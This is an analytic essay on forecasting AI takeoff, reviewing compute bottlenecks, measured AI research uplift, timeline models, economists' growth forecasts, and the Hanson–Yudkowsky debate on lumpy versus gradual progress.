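Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses an elasticity of 0.83 to illustrate the argument that they will. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, though that is still fast enough to fit a year of progress at today's pace into about twelve days. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same researchers would only double the pace. Forecasters who agree that compute will be a bottleneck can therefore still expect very different speedups, depending on the elasticity they assume.

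The condition for an explosion also depends on the elasticity, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, showed that when σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1, as before. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research has to exceed 1. If that share is one third, as Ho and Whitfill guess, r has to exceed 3, and none of their central estimates is that high. When σ is below 1, progress can explode only if new ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu thought this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

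A similar ceiling applies if compute is unlimited but people still have to do some of the work. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), if AI can do a share α of research tasks, research capacity can rise to at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what people could manage alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one research task can replace another. If σ is 0.5, the maximum is 4 times when AI can do half the tasks, 100 times when it can do 90 per cent, and 10,000 times when it can do 99 per cent.

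### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58 from the size of this shift. If that is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an explosion.

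But raw compute may be a poor measure of how many useful experiments researchers can run. Suppose a company has a hundred times as much compute per researcher as it had five years ago, and its largest model also takes a hundred times as much compute to train. Each researcher can run a hundred times as many experiments at the old model's size, but only as many at the new model's size as they could once run at the old one's. If progress depends on experiments at the size of the largest model, compute limits researchers as much as it did before.

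Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which labour combines with the number of near-frontier experiments (those close in size to a company's largest models) that the company can afford. Models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, but the companies did not respond by using more people and fewer experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

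I would not put much weight on either number.

These estimates rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 took nine times as much compute as its final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of this 27-fold gap.

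The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89, unlike the other two estimates, is below 1 and therefore implies a ceiling. With equal weights, though, that ceiling would be about 300-fold, so some other limit would probably matter first.

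### Do experiments have to be large?

The two versions produce opposite results because they differ on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Eth and Davidson thought they might not have to. If better algorithms made it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But if experiments have to match the newest model, companies will use the same algorithms to make that model more capable, and the number of full-size experiments they can run will stay the same.

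Researchers can sometimes predict the results of a large run from small ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They also expect AI researchers to waste less compute by finding bugs before a run begins, choosing more informative experiments and stopping each one as soon as it has produced the important results. Some work, such as improving prompts, needs little compute.

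In Whitfill and Wu's second version, being able to learn from experiments a thousandth of the size is like having a thousand times as many experiments. That is a large gain, but it happens once and leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. To keep easing the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, is one discovery that did carry over from small models to larger ones. It came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to the level of GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that Muon cut the training time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, and that developers later used it in much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. However, a single success is weak evidence of how many promising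 small-scale results fail in large models.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argued that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite supporting evidence from Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the initial training of language models had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, the compute available for training would cap the gains from better algorithms, and software progress would stop soon after the supply of chips stopped growing, however good the researchers were.

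Another explanation for the same data is that companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best of a fixed amount. Researchers might find many such algorithms once they tried. The historical record can't show whether this is right, because leading companies' compute never stopped growing.

### How much AI speeds up research now

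Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much more research gets done each time AI becomes a little more capable. They want to know whether progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. A 15 per cent increase in research effort therefore eventually raises efficiency by 15 per cent, which raises the ECI by about one point. If that extra point in turn raises research effort by 15 per cent, it leads to another one-point gain, and the feedback loop sustains itself. This corresponds to a *k* of 1 in Yudkowsky's reactor.

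To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave no speed-up at the start of this period, and for the end they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold *uplift*, the factor by which AI tools speed up a piece of work. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, well below the 15 per cent threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold uplift.

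The true figure may be even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their uplift, and labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research and the elasticity is 1, making people four times as productive increases research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but also list an estimate of tenfold. Using the tenfold figure roughly doubles r and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r and raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also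 expect each new point of capability to be worth more than the last.

In a note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They are most uncertain about how much better AI speeds up algorithmic progress. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that this effect has grown, but does not show that the loop could sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and compute were also growing.

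Most of the data on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from the AI companies, and the measures give different results. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but an increase in code doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in progress. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. A more direct test compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models.

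Naam's evidence of slow progress on real tasks at OpenAI is another reason to doubt the highest figures. It is still compatible with a substantial uplift, because it concerns tasks that AI can finish fairly reliably, and a researcher can save a lot of time with a tool that often needs correcting.

### Low-hanging fruit

Uplift also does not distinguish easy improvements from hard ones. Cunningham and Shetty compare research to picking apples from a tree, where AI agents pick quickly but reach only the lower branches, while people pick slowly and can reach every apple. If agents can reach a share λ of the apples, and people have left a share *h* unpicked at every height, the share left on the tree once the agents have picked all they can reach is *h* × (1 − λ).

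Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and people have already picked half of those at every height. The agents pick another 30 per cent of the original crop, leaving 20 per cent that they can't reach. Running more copies of the same agents doesn't help. People then go back to picking at their old proportional rate until a better agent arrives. Each new model therefore gives research a one-time boost, although frequent releases could make progress look like a smooth acceleration.

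The boosts can still compound. Cunningham and Shetty assume that the improvements agents find make the next generation of agents more capable. If enough improvements lie just beyond the current agents' abilities, each generation will gain more capability than the last. An explosion then depends on how many fairly easy improvements nobody has found yet.

Their evidence suggests that agents' contributions up to early 2026 were real but mostly shallow. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on training a small language model. It tried about 700 changes, and the 20 or so that helped, mostly adjustments to settings, made training about 11 per cent faster. In the nanoGPT speedrun, two improvements found with AI saved about 1 per cent each, compared with 21 per cent for Muon, which people invented. Agents did better on some narrower problems, and one system beat the best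 human version of a piece of chip code by more than 15 per cent.

In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents could add between a week and a month of professional work to a well-studied problem before getting stuck. Newer agents should get further, so the estimate doesn't show where they get stuck now.

### Measurements that would narrow the disagreement

Cunningham and colleagues and Ho and Whitfill propose many of the measurements in this table. The last row follows from the apple-picking model.

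| Uncertain quantity | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | The compute used to train major models since 2024, and how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI |
| Elasticity of substitution | How much progress teams make when a company randomly gives them different amounts of compute and labour; more cheaply, how much managers think they would gain from twice the staff, twice the compute or both |
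| Size of experiment needed | How well improvements found in small models work in models of several larger sizes |
| Effect of better AI on research | How much more researchers achieve in a randomised trial when they have a newer model instead of an older one |
| Depth of AI's contributions | How far each generation of agents can improve software that earlier agents have already worked on |

Only a few companies could make most of these measurements. Testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes enough chips for a full training run, and a company racing its competitors may not want to give half its teams less compute for an experiment. Ho and Whitfill add that even good experiments could leave researchers with a flawed model. The results would also describe research as people and AI do it now. Software gets closer to its limits as it improves, and AI researchers may learn to use compute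 differently, so both r and the elasticity could change during takeoff.

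## Disagreement about the model rather than its inputs

Better measurements of r and the elasticity of substitution would bring forecasters closer together only if they used the same model. For example, with median inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* put the superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. The AI Futures Project then rebuilt the model, and the new version, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding in 2032. Most of the delay came from a change in how the project modelled AI speeding up research. The forecasters said that improving the model had changed their views more than new evidence had, although they have since moved their dates earlier again.

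### The shape of a curve

Both versions of the model extrapolate METR's *time horizon*, the length of coding task that AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. Suppose Ruth and Sam agree that the horizon is now ten hours, that the next doubling will take four months, and that AI will replace human coders when the horizon reaches about 10,000 hours, or five years of work. That is ten doublings away. Ruth thinks every doubling will take four months, so she expects to wait 40 months. Sam thinks each will take 10 per cent less time than the one before, so he expects to wait only 26 months, even though he and Ruth agree on every number that their models share.

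Each of Sam's doublings takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into 40 months. His forecast therefore depends little on what AI can do today. If they learned that AI could only manage tasks lasting a thirtieth of a second, about a million times shorter than they had thought, Ruth would expect to wait ten years, but Sam would expect to wait only 38 months.

*AI 2027* gave a lot of weight to a curve like Sam's, which forecasters call *superexponential*. In 2025 a critic who went through the code behind its timelines identified the shape of the curve as crucial. The AI Futures Project kept the superexponential curve in its next model, arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, so the horizon has to go to infinity at some point, which an exponential curve never does. But this argument doesn't establish when that will happen. The horizon could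 grow exponentially for years before it shoots up. Ruth's and Sam's curves are only about five weeks apart after three doublings.

The AI Futures Project's new model treats the shape of the curve as an adjustable number, so anyone who disagrees can choose an exponential curve or one that flattens out. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this number can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's, which makes it easier to check but not necessarily more accurate.

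Lifland had not fully trusted the old model either. It gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and he was later glad he had.

### What the models contain

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model measures progress in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. As the AI Futures Project describes it, the model first estimates how much effective compute it would take to train AGI, using the human brain as a guide. It then divides research on software and chips into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of them than to do 20 per cent of them. As AI takes over more tasks, software and chips improve faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over still more.

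The gap between 20 and 100 per cent largely determines how long takeoff lasts. For example, if training compute and software efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap takes a little over four years to cross and a 100-fold gap about two, before counting any acceleration from AI. With Davidson's original inputs, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms improved faster than he had expected, and with newer figures the same model gives dates about a decade earlier, in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

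The AI Futures Project's model uses the time horizon instead of a comparison with the brain. In the model, AI first takes over coding, which makes experiments quicker to set up. Then its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher. Finally, AI improves itself without people until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Better coding helps less and less because compute for experiments runs short, so the speed of takeoff depends mainly on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, a software intelligence explosion can follow; otherwise, progress may fizzle until more chips arrive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the project's estimate of 1.5 years from the automated coder to AI that dominates top experts, assuming that companies go at full speed and governments don't regulate them.

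The project's model leaves out automated chip research, which Davidson's includes, and the automation of chip production and the wider economy. With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, it gave a 43 per cent chance of going from the automated coder to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60 per cent, mainly because chips and the wider economy could speed up progress even if better research taste were not enough. He raised the chance of a takeoff of less than a year only from 26 to 30 per cent, because new hardware takes longer to develop and build than new software. So two people could agree on everything in the project's model and still give quite different odds of a three-year takeoff. The calculation above of whether AI progress can sustain itself has a similar limitation. Cunningham and colleagues list separate sectors for software, hardware and data among the things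 they still want to add.

Economists' growth models usually start from the work people do throughout the economy. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, summarises one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which every task has a level of computational complexity. AI can do every task below a certain level, and that level rises exponentially. If there is a hardest task, AI eventually does every task. If that takes 20 years, growth reaches about 18 per cent a year, while wages fall by about 85 per cent. If there is always a harder task, the economy continues much as before, however good AI becomes.

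Suppose an economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and people do whatever AI can't. Each year AI takes over 3 per cent of the tasks that people still do. People then concentrate on the rest, so output grows by about 3 per cent a year, and this can continue indefinitely. Two economists could agree about what AI can do today and how quickly it is improving, but one could expect growth of 3 per cent and the other 18 per cent because they disagree about whether the list of tasks has an end.

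| | Compute-centric model (Davidson) | AI Futures Project's model, December 2025 | Growth model with hard tasks (Korinek and Suh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speeds up growth or progress? | AI that does research on software and chips | AI that writes code and chooses better experiments | Machines that replace scarce workers |
| What is missing? | What AI can already do, as measured by benchmarks | Shortages of data; automated chip research and production | Any effect of AI on the speed of AI progress |
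| What matters most to the result? | The compute AGI needs, and the gap between automating 20 and 100 per cent of research | The shape of the time-horizon curve, and whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find | Whether there is a hardest task |

It would help to know which kinds of model have forecast well, but *GATE* (2025), which presents a model of AI and the economy by Erdil, Besiroglu and others, says that researchers have done too little to compare such models' predictions with what happened. With its default inputs, GATE predicts that the world economy will be growing by 30 per cent a year by 2035. But Cunningham quotes Erdil as saying that he doesn't expect growth that fast in the United States over the next ten years, partly because the model may be wrong.

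### Three assumptions about the economy

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth. It attributes the range to three assumptions about what a model should contain.

One disagreement is about how well AI will handle hard tasks. The economist Daron Acemoglu distinguishes easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, from hard ones such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class. He estimates that AI could affect 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy, and that automating 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks, would be profitable within ten years. He assumes a saving of 27 per cent on the labour in each automated task. Since labour is only part of the cost, he estimates that productivity would rise by at most 0.71 per cent over the decade. Korinek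 thinks difficulty is a matter of degree, so AI that keeps improving will be able to do the hard tasks too. His forecast of annual growth is about 250 times Acemoglu's. AI Frontiers puts the difference at 25-fold because it compares Acemoglu's total for ten years with Korinek's growth for one.

Forecasters also make different assumptions about how much friction will slow AI's adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and legal liability to slow its spread through hospitals, and economists at the OECD also expect such obstacles to matter a great deal. Goldman Sachs expects companies to overcome them once it is profitable to do so.

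The last disagreement is about whether AI will automate innovation. A calculation by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, also in Cunningham's summary, shows how this affects a forecast. If AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 per cent more productive, and their work is 60 per cent of the economy, output rises by 18 per cent. Suppose output would otherwise grow by 1.5 per cent a year. If the 18 per cent is a one-time gain, the economy will be 59 per cent larger after 20 years. If AI also speeds up innovation enough to add one percentage point to growth every year, the economy will be 93 per cent larger. AI that replaced researchers altogether could add far more to growth.

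AI Frontiers suggests ways to test each assumption. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses and teachers hold up, hard tasks are probably proving difficult to automate. If AI spreads quickly through health care, friction is weaker than the OECD thinks. If scientific output starts to rise with computing power instead of the number of scientists, AI is automating innovation. In May the article judged that the evidence favored the skeptics on all three. This counts only weakly against explosive growth, since forecasts of it concern the next decade, not 2026.

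### AI or economics

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (October 2025), Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that they differ mainly over how capable AI will become: "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He pointed out that Acemoglu and most other academic forecasters effectively assume that AI will get no better than it is now. Korinek and Suh's fast scenarios and GATE, by contrast, assume that AI will eventually do everything.

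Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tested his claim and came to the opposite conclusion. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (generalists with highly accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. The average economist gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance.

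The survey asked for forecasts under each scenario as well as overall forecasts, because overall forecasts alone don't show why people disagree. Suppose Ruth expects growth of 4 per cent and Sam expects 2.4. If they disagree about AI, they might both expect growth of 6 per cent with rapid AI progress and 2 per cent without it, but Ruth gives rapid progress a 50 per cent chance and Sam gives it 10. If they disagree about economics, they might both give rapid progress a 50 per cent chance and expect growth of 2 per cent without it, but Ruth thinks rapid progress would raise growth to 6 per cent and Sam thinks it would raise it only to 2.8. Their overall forecasts are the same in both cases, but their forecasts for each scenario differ only in the second.

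Real forecasters are also unsure what will happen within a scenario, so Karger and colleagues asked for a range as well as a best guess. They pooled the answers, calculated the variance (a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are) and divided it into four parts. The table gives economists' results for GDP growth in 2030 and for labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) in 2050.

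| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about what happens in a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about what happens in a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in growth forecasts comes from individual economists being very unsure what will happen, rather than from disagreement between them. About 98 per cent of the disagreement concerns what the economy would do in a given scenario.

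Economists still disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. These differences contribute little to the variance because economists don't expect rapid progress to change growth much. Their median growth forecast for 2030 was 3.3 per cent in the rapid scenario, 2.6 in the moderate one and 2.0 in the slow one. On average, they expected rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth. The contribution to variance depends on the square of that effect, so if they had expected ten points, the same disagreement about likelihood would have contributed a hundred times as much.

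The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed widely about how likely the slow one was, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 17 to 60 per cent. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the calculation treats any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics.

The scenarios are broad. Each covers research, coding, creative work and robots, so two people who assume rapid progress may imagine quite different machines. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The scenarios also stop in 2030, which is a more serious problem for studying takeoff. Given the rapid scenario, one economist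 might expect AI to level off after 2030, while another expects superintelligence by 2032. Their forecasts for 2050 would then differ because they disagree about AI, but the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues also say that the survey may have missed the most extreme views in the AI industry, and that the historical data shown beside the questions may have pulled forecasts towards past growth.

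Still, other evidence supports their conclusion. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, lists reasons economists gave for expecting growth near its usual rate, including slow adoption, shortages of chips and energy, and an ageing population. These would matter even if AI improved quickly. Karger and colleagues also compared their results with those of a separate expert panel in February 2026. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent chance, twice the median in the main survey, but the panel's economic forecasts were much the same. Cunningham himself had noticed that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI and little change in the economy, though he thought uncertainty and disagreement might be hiding more dramatic expectations.

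Cunningham and Karger's group can both be right about the forecasts they studied. Published models make very different assumptions about AI, which explains much of the gap between Acemoglu's and Korinek's forecasts. But it can't explain why the surveyed economists' forecasts are so far below Korinek's. Assuming rapid progress, the economists gave a median forecast of 3.5 per cent for 2050, and even the AI experts' median was only 5.3 per cent. If the economists disagreed with Korinek only about AI, their forecasts under that assumption should have been close to his 18 per cent.

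Cunningham could reply that the rapid scenario has AI surpassing people at most tasks, whereas Korinek and Suh get 18 per cent growth only when it can do all of them. In a model with hard tasks, the few that remain can hold back the whole economy. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because GATE predicts growth of 12 per cent a year when AI has automated only 40 per cent of tasks. Economists who expect 3.5 per cent must therefore expect the economy to respond differently from how it does in GATE. A future survey could separate the two explanations by asking economists to forecast growth on the assumption that AI has been able to do every job more cheaply than people for ten years. Forecasts near 18 per cent would support Cunningham's explanation, and forecasts near 4 per cent would support Karger's.

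## A few large insights or many small ones

Most of the models in the last section treat AI progress as a smooth curve, as if it came from many small improvements (*granular* innovation). If most progress comes from a few large discoveries instead (*lumpy* innovation), a smooth curve could predict future progress poorly.

Suppose ten laboratories work separately, and each finds about 100 improvements a year that make its AI 1 per cent better. A lucky laboratory that finds 120 will end the year only about 22 per cent ahead of an average rival. Now suppose there are three discoveries to make, each of which makes AI ten times better. Whoever makes the first is ten times ahead and can use the better AI to look for the second. Outsiders can watch progress build up across many companies if it comes from many small improvements, but if it depends on a few large discoveries, one project can leap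 ahead with little warning.

The dispute is therefore as much about where a takeoff happens as how fast it is. The economist Robin Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace almost all workers, but thinks it will spread across the world. In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness* (2018), he wrote that unusually lumpy progress was the main reason he knew of to expect the change to be more concentrated.

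### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list in 1998 about whether progress in AI comes from a few large insights or many small ones. Hanson thought that if half a dozen big insights explained most of the progress, someone could write them on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at programming AI as anyone else. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, replied that the central idea of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. This is a good answer to Hanson's argument, though it doesn't show that AI depends on only a few such ideas.

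They returned to the question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* contains the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. By 2011, they had narrowed much of the disagreement to whether a mind's power comes mainly from its *architecture* (its basic design) or its *content* (the knowledge and skills it has accumulated).

Hanson compared a mind to New York. The city has many design faults, but a better-planned city in the desert wouldn't attract many people, because New York's strength comes from everything its inhabitants already do there. He argued that, according to research on innovation, most of the value comes from many small improvements, such as those that gradually made locomotives faster and more efficient. Intelligence covers almost every mental task, so he thought it especially unlikely that one or two discoveries would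 improve all of it at once.

He also cited Douglas Lenat, who built EURISKO, a program that could improve its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky admired EURISKO, but Lenat concluded that what AI lacked was knowledge, and went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense facts. Yudkowsky had said in 1998 that Cyc had failed to reach any of its major goals. Hanson acknowledged in 2011 that Cyc still didn't learn quickly, though he thought it might have too little content or the wrong kind.

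Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. His main evidence was again human evolution. People and chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas, and their ancestors separated only about five million years ago, too recently for much complicated new machinery to have evolved. Yet chimpanzees take no part in science or the economy. He also argued that the basic design of the brain can't be enormously complicated, because people have only about 30,000 genes for the whole body. He guessed that AI needed about ten more insights as large as Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes, rather than one or a thousand.

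In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence may be like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". This argument doesn't require an AI that improves itself.

Hanson agreed that something important had changed in humans but thought it was the ability to share culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so each generation could add to it. Culture may bring few benefits until there is enough of it, which would explain why a small biological difference eventually had such large effects. On this account, people needed one change that let them accumulate culture. Hanson thought an AI in a basement could overtake the world only if there were several more changes like that, or one of extraordinary power.

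The evolutionary evidence fits both accounts, and it comes from a single case. The argument from genes is also weaker than it looks, because it limits only how complicated a newborn's brain can be, while Hanson's claim was about what an adult knows after decades of learning from other people.

They were also unsure how large a leap they were discussing. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario required an AI's capacity to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might take years to reach the critical point and then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before developing advanced nanotechnology. He said a two-year takeoff would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson answered that if people noticed after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years.

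The 2011 debate was held at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had. Before the debate, 45 people agreed and 40 disagreed. Afterwards, 32 agreed and 33 disagreed, so Hanson, who opposed the motion, won by one vote, and the number of people with an opinion fell by 20. He thought the result was weak evidence of his performance, since contrarians usually win such debates.

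Yudkowsky and Hanson also discussed how much AI projects would copy from each other. Yudkowsky said that projects of the time mostly wrote their own code and shared little, like species that can't interbreed. Hanson expected a mature industry to have common standards and a lot of leaks. If a team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, the rivals probably have thirty that the team lacks, so its overall lead will be small. This argument only works if the insights are similarly valuable. If one of the team's thirty is worth more than all the others combined, the team could be far ahead until somebody copies it.

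### AlphaGo Zero and research citations

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed earlier versions trained on human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence for his side, because the program improved very quickly without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes happen, but that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

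How much an advance should change your confidence in a view depends on how likely the advance was under each view. Suppose you give the lumpy view a 10 per cent chance, and an advance like AlphaGo Zero is four times as likely if that view is right as if it is wrong. One such advance should raise your estimate to about 31 per cent, and a second, independent one to about 64 per cent. But AlphaGo Zero mastered a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and could generate as much practice as it needed, so its success may not have been much more likely on the lumpy view.

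Hanson also suggested a test that wouldn't depend on single examples. Researchers tend to cite large advances more than small ones, so citations should be unusually uneven in a field that relies on a few large advances. But if you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same in most fields. If AI relied on large advances much more than other fields do, its citations should be more uneven than theirs. Hanson predicted that recent work in machine learning would show the usual distribution, though he gave no figures.

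He later suggested a possible reply for his opponents, which is that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field. Two fields would then have the same citation pattern even if the best paper was worth ten times as much as the second best in one field and only twice as much in the other. Hanson thought this would be surprising. But the research he cited gives a reason to take it seriously, since papers that already have many citations attract more of them. This could produce similar citation patterns in every field, however lumpy the underlying advances were.

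A reader of Hanson's post also objected that many small advances can produce a sudden jump if nothing works until the last one is in place. The first nuclear bomb depended on many small improvements, none of which produced a nuclear explosion by itself. Together they took the yield from nothing to the equivalent of about 22,000 tonnes of TNT.

### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) examined how often technologies make sudden leaps. It measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump counts as 95 years.

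The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of at least a hundred years. They judged whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend or might reflect sparse or noisy data. Twelve trends, or 32 per cent, had a jump of at least a hundred years that was also a clear break.

| Development | What improved | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
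| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 years |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Share of images that a program labels wrongly | Under 10 years |
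| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | No jump of 10 years or more |

The 32 per cent comes from a search for jumps, so it does not estimate how often they occur in technology in general. AI Impacts (2019) had collected about ninety suggestions of developments that might have been sudden, but had not examined or finished around fifty of them, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post, separately counts big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. If only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, as the post supposes, the figure would be 8 per cent.

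*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that clear breaks from a trend, equal to at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, happened about once in a thousand years in each trend. These jumps accounted for an average of 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. This supports Hanson's view that most progress is gradual, but it also means that a large jump in AI would not be unprecedented.

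The results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than ordinary explosives but were not clearly cheaper for the same effect. Grace found that features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. This suggests we should expect more jumps on individual AI tasks than in broad measures of ability.

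Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but their speed made no difference to the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly across. By then they were about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Someone who followed only the speed of ships would have been astonished, but could have seen the jump coming by also following the range of aeroplanes.

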